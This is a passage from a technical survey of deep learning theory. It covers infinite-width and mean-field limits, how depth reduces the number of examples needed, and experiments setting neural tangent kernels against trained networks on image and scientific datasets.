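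Yang and Hu prove that such networks have an infinite-width limit at any depth, for a fixed number of training steps, but they give no rate of convergence to it as m grows. The limit is hard to compute because the same matrix W carries signals forward during prediction and backward during training, which correlates the neurons' values at different steps. In 2025, Chen, Yang, Zhao and Gu proved that, under conditions on the activation, any point to which stochastic gradient descent converges in this limit is a global minimum. They assume that training converges, as Nguyen and Pham do, and don't show how fast.

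Dynamical mean-field theory describes the same limit without tracking the weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) follow two kernels for each hidden layer, one that compares the activations for two inputs at two training times and one that compares the signals coming back from the output. At infinite width both kernels are deterministic. Given the kernels, each neuron is an independent random process driven by Gaussian noise, and averaging over these processes must reproduce the kernels. To solve the equations, one guesses the kernels, simulates many neurons, computes new kernels from them and repeats.

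The method predicts the whole course of training, including how the features change, but it requires very large kernels. For n examples and T steps, each kernel has nT rows and nT columns, which is 10¹² entries for 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, point out that the equations describe the learned features only implicitly. Most such analyses also hold the dataset fixed while the width grows, and Huang and Deng name finite width and finite data as the main frontier for this kind of theory.

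### One step in a deep linear network

Bhandarkar and Hanin get an explicit formula by simplifying the problem. Their networks are linear, σ(z) = z, use the scaling of Bordelon and Pehlevan, and take one gradient step of size η. Let K be the table of input similarities x_i·x_j/d. As the width goes to infinity, the feature kernel of hidden layer ℓ starts at K and becomes

K + (η² D_ℓ/n²) K y yᵀ K, with D_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

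The new term makes inputs with similar targets y look more alike. It grows quickly with depth, with D_ℓ equal to 1 in the first hidden layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth. It grows because the change in each layer passes upward and adds to the aligned change that the next layer makes itself. Layer ℓ therefore receives ℓ aligned contributions, which make ℓ² the largest term in D_ℓ.

Stronger features do not necessarily give better predictions. Kernel ridge regression on the new kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a single constant, which is at least 1 and equals 1 when there is no ridge penalty. The penalty shrinks predictions, and the constant reverses part of that shrinkage in both signal and noise.

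If the inputs vary equally in all directions, this step never beats ridge regression on the original inputs with the best penalty. It can help when one direction has more variance than the others and the target depends on that direction. For example, if n = 0.2d and that direction has 11 times the variance of the others, Bhandarkar and Hanin's theorem guarantees an advantage when the target's squared weight along it is between about 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. The formula covers only the first step, and a linear network cannot fit a nonlinear target.

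### Very deep residual networks

Residual networks avoid two of the obstacles by design. Each block adds a small two-layer network to a running list of D numbers:

z_next = z + (1/(Lm)) Σ u_j σ(θ_j·z), with j running from 1 to m,

where L is the number of blocks and u_j is now a list of D numbers. The weights of every neuron have a fixed length however wide the blocks are, so a distribution of neurons at each depth describes the network. The neurons also stay different, because each one reads z through its own θ_j. As L grows, the running list follows a differential equation in which depth takes the place of time.

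Chizat proved in 2025 that the outputs differ from this limit by at most order

1/L + 1/√(Lm)

after a fixed number of gradient steps, when D is fixed. Randomness averages out over the total number of neurons Lm, so the blocks don't have to be wide. With 100 blocks of 100 neurons, the bound is 0.02 times a constant. If the factor in front of each block is larger by α, the second term grows by α, and as α goes to infinity the network becomes lazy. For blocks of this kind, the scale that keeps the features moving as D grows is √D/(Lm), and the second term becomes √(D/(Lm)).

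This is a rate for the distance to the limit, not for the training loss. The output is still not linear in the distributions. Nguyen and Pham describe an earlier mean-field analysis of residual networks that gives conditions under which a stationary point is a global minimum, but the analysis needs strong assumptions about how widely the final neurons are spread.

### Proofs that depth saves examples

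None of these limits shows that a deeper network learns better. Proofs that depth helps use hierarchical target functions. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) study targets of the form g(p(x)) on Gaussian inputs, where p is a polynomial of degree k in all d coordinates and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. For example, p can be the sum of squares of one half of the coordinates minus the sum of squares of the other half.

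The target here is g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in d variables and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. A kernel method treats the target as a single polynomial of degree kq and needs about d^(kq) examples. For a large class of p, a three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs only about d^k, up to logarithmic factors. The following numbers are for d = 100 and leave out constants.

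| Degree of p | Degree of g | Kernel | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 3 | 10¹² | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 2 | 10¹² | 10⁶ |

The first layer can stay frozen at random values. With about d^k examples, training the middle weights fits the degree-k part of the target. This part is nearly a multiple of p if g has a linear part and p is spread over many coordinates, because the nonlinear part of g(p) then consists almost entirely of higher-degree terms. The neurons in the second hidden layer become functions of p, and the output layer only has to fit the one-dimensional function g. An earlier proof by Nichani, Damian and Lee needed about d⁴ examples for quadratic p.

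This resembles the single large step that finds one direction in a two-layer network, but the learned feature is now nonlinear. Existing guarantees for two-layer networks do not cover these targets, because each neuron in such a network depends on only one direction of the input, while p depends on all directions. Whether a two-layer network could learn these targets another way remains open.

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) prove a separation between two-layer and three-layer networks for the target max(0, 1 − |x|). Under a suitable input distribution, no two-layer network can approximate it with a size polynomial in both the dimension and the inverse of the error. They use a multilayer mean-field limit to prove that gradient-based training of a three-layer network with polynomially many neurons does learn it. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) study longer hierarchies and prove, for a controlled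 training procedure, that each trained layer reduces the dimension of the problem left for the next.

Training one layer at a time can fail when the levels of the target function interfere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyse targets such as S(x) + εT(S(x)), where S and T are quadratic and ε is small. A first layer trained alone learns S with an error of order ε, because part of εT(S(x)) also looks quadratic in x. If that layer is then frozen, the layers above it build on a distorted S. When the layers train together, the upper layer gradually fits εT(S(x)), which removes the interference from the training errors, and the gradient then corrects the first layer. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

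They prove that stochastic gradient descent learns such hierarchies in polynomial time even when the number of levels grows slowly with d, while every kernel method needs time that grows faster than any fixed power of d. They know of no efficient way to train two-layer networks to learn these hierarchies, but do not prove that none exists. Their networks have quadratic activations and extra connections between layers, and each level of the target has to contribute much less than the one below it.

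For architectures beyond the reach of such proofs, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate the number of examples by a heuristic. They consider networks trained for a long time with noise and weight decay, and ask how likely a random network is to match the target already. If that probability is p₀, the noise level is ν and a random network has mean squared error E₀ on the training data, learning requires at least about

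n = (2ν/E₀) ln(1/p₀)

examples. With ν = E₀ and p₀ = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is 2,000. To estimate p₀ for a deep network, Rubin and colleagues compare a few patterns for each layer. The neurons may stay random, their similarities may stretch along one feature, or a few neurons may specialise in that feature. The least unlikely combination gives the estimate and also predicts how the features will change. The resulting scaling laws agreed with experiments on two- and three-layer networks, convolutional networks and attention heads, although the choice of patterns relies on judgment and the method yields exponents, not constants.

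## Experiments that set kernels against trained networks

The proofs that learned features beat fixed ones use inputs and targets that theorists chose, so they don't show how large the advantage is on photographs or molecules. Many experiments have tried to measure it. Most use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. They compare finite networks with the random-feature and tangent kernels, which have exact formulas at infinite width. The mean-field model has no fixed kernel, so these experiments test it only indirectly, through finite networks whose neurons can change during training.

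### Does a real network stay near its linear approximation?

In MNIST tests by Fang and colleagues, large learning rates and momentum moved the weights further. With these techniques, the linearised model no longer followed a network of 5,000 neurons, and the network performed better than it did without them. Leaving the lazy regime was therefore an advantage on this dataset.

Chizat and colleagues tested more directly whether lazy training reduces accuracy. They trained networks of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with targets from a fixed network of three neurons. As they increased the size of the starting weights, the test loss rose until it levelled off at the linearised model's value. They also recorded the lowest test loss reached during training, to check that a lack of regularisation was not the cause. In a second test, also in 100 dimensions, widening the network led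 to high test error with α = √m, but the error stayed close to zero with α = 1.

They then trained convolutional networks in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the starting output of VGG-11, a standard 11-layer image network, and multiplied the result by a factor between 1 (ordinary training) and 10 million. Test accuracy dropped substantially as the factor grew, then levelled off. In a second comparison, they used a VGG-11 made eight times wider and a residual network made seven times wider. With the factor at 10 million, every ReLU neuron was active on the same inputs before and after training, a strong sign that the networks were effectively linear in their weights.

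| Network | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 61.0% | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| Wide residual network | 55.0% | 56.7% | 91.0% |

The training accuracies show that these results are not a fair measure of kernels. In theory, a wide enough lazy network can fit any labels, but if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table is tiny, this can take longer than any practical training run. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in a linearised convolutional network that averages over image positions before its output. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. The paper attributes this to the averaging, which makes the kernel's eigenvalues more uneven by a factor equal to the number of pixels,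 here 1,024.

Finite width also hurts performance, because a kernel estimated from one random network is only an approximation. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du et al., 2019) reports that this kind of linearisation can lower accuracy by five percentage points even when the task is only to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. Measuring how well the kernel itself performs requires computing it exactly and solving the linear equations for the coefficients.

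### Exact kernels on photographs

Arora and colleagues computed convolutional tangent kernels on all of CIFAR-10, which other researchers had considered infeasible for networks with average pooling. They compared each kernel with a trained network of the same design and 1,024 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width. To make the comparison fair, they trained the networks without weight decay, altered copies of the images or other common aids.

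| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels are more accurate than the networks at three layers and, without pooling, at up to six. Otherwise the networks are more accurate, and with pooling the best network leads the best kernel by about six points. Going from 3 to 11 layers raises the pooled kernel's accuracy by seven points, whereas added depth did almost nothing for fully connected kernels on handwritten digits. This fits the theory, because the proof that deep kernels equal shallow ones covers only fully connected networks. Without pooling, added depth hardly changes the kernel's accuracy but improves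 the network's by more than 15 points.

A six-point gap could come from finite width, from features that change during training, or from the training procedure. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing one setting at a time, starting from a baseline with a small learning rate and no regularization penalty. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. In the baseline, the kernels did better than the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks without pooling, but worse than the convolutional networks with pooling.

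Much of the kernels' lead over fully connected networks came from randomness in the networks' starting weights. Averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap, and subtracting the starting output also helped. Both results fit the theory, which predicts that a lazy network's starting output f_start remains in its final prediction as noise. For the convolutional networks without pooling, weight decay and early stopping together added 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake the kernels. Weight decay conflicts with lazy training, so a lazy network probably can't get this gain.

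There is also a mathematical reason why the kernel does badly on networks without pooling. A convolutional layer shares its weights across positions, so shifting the image shifts the layer's outputs. In the infinite-width limit without pooling, this sharing has no effect on the predictions. Lee and colleagues found that a wide convolutional network was as sensitive to shifted images as a fully connected network, but that a narrow convolutional network with weight decay was much less sensitive.

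They also found that the random-feature kernel usually did better than the tangent kernel when they tuned the ridge penalty separately for each. With altered copies of the images, the best accuracies for the random-feature and tangent kernels were 62.4% and 61.5% for fully connected designs, 73.2% and 70.5% for convolutional designs without pooling, and 84.8% and 83.7% with pooling. The tangent kernel corresponds to training every layer and the random-feature kernel to training only the last, but the tangent model's theoretical advantage, its larger number of weights per neuron, no longer matters at infinite width.

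### Millions of examples

Kernel regression on large datasets takes a lot of computation and storage. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that computing one good convolutional kernel on CIFAR-10 takes about 300 GPU hours, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel. Their largest kernel matrix covered five million images and took up about 100 terabytes. Approximations that needed less computation lost a lot of accuracy on 1.6 million images, so the team solved the full equations by an iterative method.

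Researchers tested whether kernels lag behind networks only because networks train on altered copies of the images, such as flipped, cropped or recoloured versions. They used such copies to expand CIFAR-10 to 20 times its size. The kernel of Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional design, then reached 91.2% accuracy, which they believed was the highest published for a kernel method. A trained Myrtle network reaches 96.0%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs, the kernel got 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

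The simpler designs give the following test accuracies when both the kernels and the trained networks use altered copies of the training data. Lee and colleagues obtained the pooled kernel's figure by averaging the predictions of 32 kernels, each fitted to a different altered batch.

| Design | Kernel | Network, small learning rate, no weight decay | Network, large learning rate, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
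| Fully connected | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |

Lee and colleagues' finding that kernels beat fully connected networks holds for training on the original images but not with augmentation. The comparison with augmentation isn't entirely even, since the first two kernels used at most 20 versions of each image, while network training usually generates new versions on every pass. The middle column is the closest to the conditions of the kernel theorems, and there the kernels are within three points of the networks in every row. The last column is closer to how people train networks in practice.

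In these comparisons, limited numerical precision can also make a kernel look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues found that pooled kernels begin to fail at around 10,000 examples in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors overwhelm the smallest eigenvalues.

### Where kernels match or beat networks

Kernels do relatively well when data are scarce. Kim (2020) recounts in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* that tangent kernels outperformed both the corresponding networks and random forests on tasks with few examples.

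Kernels can also match or slightly beat trained networks on larger datasets. Adlam and colleagues trained the Myrtle kernel on 1.6 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, and it reached 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set. A residual network trained on images from the same synthetic collection had reached 89.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the kernel reached 44.7% without data augmentation, between the 43.1% and 45.39% of two modern networks.

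On a protein-design benchmark with 82,000 to 284,000 training examples, Adlam and colleagues compared kernel predictions with the best earlier results on six splits of the data. The kernel's rank correlation with the measured values was higher on three splits (0.64 against 0.48 in the most favourable case) and lower on the other three. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, a kernel derived from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for ordinary finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best method on the leaderboard.

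Tuning may confound these results. Adlam and colleagues tried 1,000 settings for each of the two scientific tasks, while the networks' scores came from other groups who may have searched less. Uneven tuning can favour either side. In *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021), a convolutional kernel reached 87.9% and a finite ReLU network of the same kind about 83%, but finding a competitive finite network was not a goal of that work. For the deeper Myrtle designs, the finite network outperforms the kernel.

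These kernel wins are consistent with the separation proofs, which concern particular families of target functions. A fixed kernel can need fewer examples than a network when its built-in similarity measure suits the task, because the network has to learn that measure.

### How fast the error falls with more data

Comparing two models at a single dataset size can mislead if their error curves have different slopes. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured the slopes, mainly on the task of telling dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic photographs. They trained three models with the same optimiser: a Myrtle network under the NTK scaling, its linearisation at initialisation, and the infinite-width tangent kernel. The three must agree at infinite width, so any difference is an effect of finite width.

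The test error fell roughly as n^(−β), with the following exponents.

| Method | Exponent β | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel at finite width | 0.185 | 42 times as many |
| Tangent kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times as many |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as many |

If the network and the infinite-width kernel had equal errors at 1,000 examples, the network would have about half the kernel's error at a million, and the kernel would have the lower error below 1,000. This is one way to explain why kernels succeed on small datasets but lose to networks on large ones.

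The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's at learning rates from ten times lower to three times higher, where it ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, and also without momentum, without early stopping and with full batches. Networks of width 16 and 1,024 had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Vyas and colleagues claim only that some tasks show this gap. Adlam and colleagues found that kernels based on more sophisticated architectures have higher exponents, so the size of the gap presumably depends on the architecture.

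The limit theorems imply that a network under the NTK scaling performs like the kernel once it is wide enough, so if the kernel does worse than a narrower network, extra width must eventually hurt. Vyas and colleagues found that with 4,000 training examples, the network's error first fell as they added channels and then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer when the task was to tell odd from even house numbers, with 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels. Lee and colleagues had also found that an intermediate width was best for one type of convolutional network. The theorems are correct about the limit, but the networks that work best are some distance from it. The kernel description needs a width much larger than the number of training examples, n, and most networks in practice have a width much smaller than n.

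### Effective dimension

Kernels do much better on clean images than one would expect from the polynomial thresholds. According to those thresholds, a kernel needs about d² examples to learn a quadratic function, which is more than nine million for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072. The experiments in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), by Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, offer an explanation.

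They consider inputs in which d₀ signal directions each have variance r² and the remaining d − d₀ directions each have variance 1. The target depends only on the signal directions. One signal direction then accounts for a share r²/(d₀r² + d − d₀) of the total variance. The reciprocal of this share is

d₀ + (d − d₀)/r²,

which is the number of equally strong directions that would make up the whole input. Up to a factor of about two, it equals what Ghorbani and colleagues call the effective dimension,

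d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

They prove that the effective dimension replaces d in the polynomial thresholds for kernel ridge regression. If the signal directions are strong, the kernel behaves as if the irrelevant directions had been removed. The thresholds below are for d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the sizes Ghorbani and colleagues used in simulations.

| Signal variance r² | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic target | Examples for a cubic target |
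|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

A network can point its neurons along the signal directions however weak they are, so the error of the best network of a given width does not depend on r². In the simulations, trained networks had much lower test errors than the tangent kernel, and the kernel's errors for different values of r² nearly fell on a single curve when plotted against log n / log d_eff. The networks' errors also rose as the signal became weaker, though more slowly than the kernel's. The theorem about the best network doesn't explain this rise because it does not cover learning from a finite sample, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave the question open.

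Photographs resemble the favourable case. Most of their variation lies in low spatial frequencies (broad patches of light and dark), and the labels seem to depend mostly on these too. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. The noise spreads the variance over more directions, raising the effective dimension. The untouched frequencies contain over 95% of the variation in the original images.

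Researchers compared a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons with mean-field initialisation, the tangent model of the same width, a random-feature model with about the same number of trainable weights, and both infinite-width kernels. On clean images, all had similar accuracy. As the noise grew to three times the magnitude of the image, the accuracy of all the fixed-feature methods fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less. In a smaller test with 10,000 greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and cats, the network's lead over the tangent kernel grew from 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points.

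In a second test, they replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, so that only the weaker, high-frequency part of each image could help identify it. The kernels again got worse much faster than the networks. The same happened with a convolutional network and its kernel on CIFAR-10.

Unlike a comparison of accuracies on a fixed dataset, this design changes the data while keeping the architectures the same, so a poor choice of architecture cannot easily explain why the gap widens. However, Ghorbani and colleagues chose the penalties by test accuracy, which they argued matters little with large test sets. The aeroplane and cat test had only 2,000 images, so the initial gap of 0.6 points amounts to 12 images, though the later gap of 4.5 points amounts to 90. The noise is also artificial. The experiments show that kernels depend on the alignment between the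 strong directions of the input and the directions that matter for the label, but they do not show how often real tasks lack this alignment.

### What learned features add

A network and a kernel differ in several ways, so Fang and colleagues isolated the effect of the features by keeping the fitting method the same and changing only the source of the first-layer weights. They trained 1,000 two-layer networks of 100 neurons on MNIST from different random starts. They then trained a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data, on the first-layer weights of these networks. Neurons drawn from this model had visible patterns that the Gaussian starting weights lacked.

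They froze 1,000 such neurons and trained only the output weights, as in the random-feature model, and the result was better than with 1,000 Gaussian neurons. They then repeated the comparison with tangent features. Both sets of features reached very small training errors, but those built on the generated neurons had clearly lower test error. This supports the mean-field description. The generated neurons worked well even though they were drawn independently, so the distribution of neurons contained much of what training had learned.

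Fang and colleagues also trained a network of 10,000 neurons with weight decay, kept only ten of the neurons and refitted the output weights. Choosing the ten with probabilities based on their output weights worked far better than choosing them uniformly at random. This suggests that many neurons contributed little, as in their test with four target neurons.

These tests show that trained features are better, but not that they are easy to obtain, because the generative model learned from 100,000 neurons already trained on the labels. MNIST is also an easy dataset, on which ordinary kernels do well.

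Vyas and colleagues asked how the features depend on the amount of data. They trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 examples, computed the tangent kernel at the final weights, and used each kernel to fit 500 examples. The kernels kept improving as the networks were trained on more data. But a kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of examples still had a worse exponent than the network itself when they gave both more data. The tangent kernel also kept improving through most of training, although earlier studies had suggested that it settles after a few passes over the data.

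*Depth-induced NTK* (2025) compares the usual width-based tangent kernel with one based on a network's depth, before and after training, on samples of up to 1,500 images divided equally between training and testing. At initialisation the depth-based kernel was less accurate. After training the two were similar on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the depth-based kernel was significantly better on CIFAR-10. The experiments used at most 750 training images, so they are weak evidence about large datasets, but they show that the ranking of two kernels at initialisation can change during training.

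*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a trained network with kernel regression at predicting a critical temperature of materials. The trained network had an error of 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the tangent kernel at the trained weights and 21.7 kelvin with the tangent kernel at the random initial weights. Both kernel fits used the same architecture and regression method, so nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from how training changed the features. The final network is therefore close to a kernel method, as the lazy picture suggests, but its kernel depends on the labels, and no formula gives it in advance.
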